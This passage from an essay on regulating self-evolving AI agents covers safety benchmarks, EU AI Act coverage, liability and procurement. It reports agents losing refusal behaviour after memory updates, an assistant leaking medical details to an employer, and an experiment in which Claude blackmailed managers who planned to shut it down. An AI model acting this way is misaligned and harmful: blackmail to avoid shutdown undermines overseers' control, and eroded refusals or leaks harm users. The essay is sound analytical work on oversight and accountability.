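| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the memories. Memories from harmless tasks describe how to finish a job but never when to refuse one, so they push the model towards acting. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In this version of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate on the web tasks started at 37%, and was 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with memories.

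Comparing averages before and after updates doesn't show which update caused a particular failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, addresses this by pairing each evolving agent with a copy that doesn't evolve. For example, an assistant might learn to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record when preparing for a medical appointment, and later reveal the same details to an employer. Over 48 sequences of tasks, the evolving agents usually completed more tasks but had safety failures that their copies did not. The results show that such failures happen, but not how often they would in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues searched for task wordings that made the evolving agent fail while its copy stayed safe. The copies' clean record is therefore partly a result of this selection.

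The remedies tried so far have been only partly effective. Telling Shao and colleagues' programming agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. Das and colleagues had some success with a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, though the AISI incident is a reason not to rely on such a monitor alone.

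A developer could also test each update before accepting it. Kang and colleagues' check rejects a new harness if it fails too many tasks that the old one solved, and it could also include harmful requests that the agent must still refuse. That would be more useful than further proof that the agent is improving, because evidence that a system reuses its memories or skills doesn't show that doing so is safe (*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026).

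### How the EU AI Act covers agents

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, before language-model agents were in common use, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that it still covers most agents because its basic term is "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. All five example systems seem to qualify, since autonomy can be at any level and adaptation is optional. The disputes about loops and learning therefore do not affect whether a system meets the definition.

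Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain existing EU laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Intended use is hard to determine for a general-purpose agent because the same tool loop might repair a date function one day and sort university applications the next. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

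In June 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how their providers can comply. The code comes closest to treating the agent as a model in its loop, because it calls for testing models with tools and scaffolding, not only on single requests. An assessor in the AISI case who relied only on direct questions would have fallen short of this standard. The code also lists adaptive learning among the capabilities providers should consider, and requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

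Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act as a whole nevertheless rests on three assumptions that agents undermine: that one can say where a system ends when it is released, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides clearly among the people involved. The tool loop with memory strains the second assumption even though its weights never change. The Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and their providers to manage risk continuously, so it doesn't treat a single test as sufficient. But it was designed for systems whose results people can easily judge right or wrong. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer to measure its accuracy against.

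### Who answers for an unintended action

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company and told it to advance a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. The model read in the company's emails that its managers planned to shut it down. It then threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. No user had asked for blackmail, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can intend anything. If liability required someone to have intended the harm, there might therefore be nobody to hold responsible.

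An alternative is to hold people responsible for the risks they could have controlled. This can be difficult to apply because several people usually share control. In the AISI incident, Anthropic had trained the model, while the institute had set the task and allowed internet access. If the incident had caused damage, a court could reasonably have looked at both. The company that supplies a model generally understands it best, but the company that builds it into a product knows more about the tools, and whoever uses the product knows more about the setting.

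The AI Act similarly divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. If a company repurposes someone else's system in a way that makes it high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documents, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly said that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses.

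A self-evolving agent makes it harder to trace a failure to any of them. The refund agent changed because a customer gave it a high rating. No developer wrote that rating, and the customer had no reason to think it dangerous, so it would be unfair to blame the customer. The company that let ratings change the agent's behaviour without a check is a better candidate for blame, because it could have foreseen that some ratings would reward bad decisions. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to have goals or norms of its own. One can accept Timaite and Castelle's warning about companies that blame their products and still hold that a product acted in a way nobody intended.

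### Buying and testing "agentic" systems

Loose definitions cause trouble for buyers before anything goes wrong. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank focused on defence, compares how leading companies describe agents across seven features, including planning, memory, learning and the use of a language model. Autonomy is the only feature they all require, and they disagree even about that. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that a model writing a sonnet on request is a rudimentary agent.

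If a defence ministry asks for "agentic capabilities", one supplier can offer a chatbot and another a system that acts across many databases, and both would meet the requirement. The ministry may get much less than it expected, or a system with more autonomy than it realised. Testing is also difficult because no single set of tests suits everything that companies sell as agentic. CSIS also notes that a supplier can avoid scrutiny by describing a powerful system as a simple assistant.

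CSIS recommends classifying systems by how they fit into an organisation. Buyers would ask where a system sits in a decision process, what it may start without approval, who else it works with, and who is responsible when it acts. The answers would determine how the system is tested. A system that only gives advice might need fairly light testing, while an autonomous one connected to critical systems would need realistic scenarios, deliberate attacks and exercises with the people who will use it.

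CSIS presents this as a relational account, in which agency emerges from a system's place among people and institutions. CSIS's questions are useful even if the account is wrong. For example, someone who thinks agency requires a metabolism can still ask whether a program may launch an operation without approval.

### Whether the law needs the word

This suggests that legislators could regulate by risk and leave "agent" undefined. The strongest reason is that whether a system counts as an agent often doesn't indicate how risky it is. A fixed workflow that installs its corrections automatically can do more harm than a tool loop that waits for approval, yet only the tool loop is an agent on the loop view. A law that regulated agents under that definition would exempt the workflow even when it was the more dangerous system.

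Companies can also design products to fall outside a legal definition. If the law adopted Anthropic's distinction, a company might move a few decisions from the model into fixed code and call the result a workflow. LangChain's broader definition would still cover some of these products, but it would also cover a program that only sorts customers' messages. The AI Agent Index requires a product to show agentic properties to a significant degree, which is workable for a catalogue but vague for a law that imposes penalties.

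However, a law that regulates risk has to specify what to look for. Because the AI Act relies on intended use, a general-purpose agent can fall outside categories that suit narrower products. Some dangers also come from the features used to define agency. A system that takes many steps before anyone checks the result can compound its mistakes, and a system that learns in use can change enough that its earlier safety test no longer applies. If the rules don't mention these features, regulators may keep testing single answers from systems that now act over many steps and learn as they go.

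Rules should probably specify the relevant features of a system and leave out the word "agency." A regulator can ask what a system may do without a person's approval, whether anyone can undo its actions, and what can change after the assessment. Most of these questions can be answered from the system's code and permissions, without settling what agency is. A definition can still set the scope of a particular document, as it does for Reid and colleagues.

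Under such rules, the one-shot model would need little more than a competent developer to review its corrections. The duties on the fixed workflow and the tool loop would depend mainly on whether they can install corrections by themselves. For the tool loop with memory, the regulator would also have to decide which changes to the notes require a new test. Retesting after every note would be impractical, but the refund agent went wrong after a single rating. This problem is harder for the weight-updating agent, because a developer can't read a change in the weights the way they can read a new note before accepting it.
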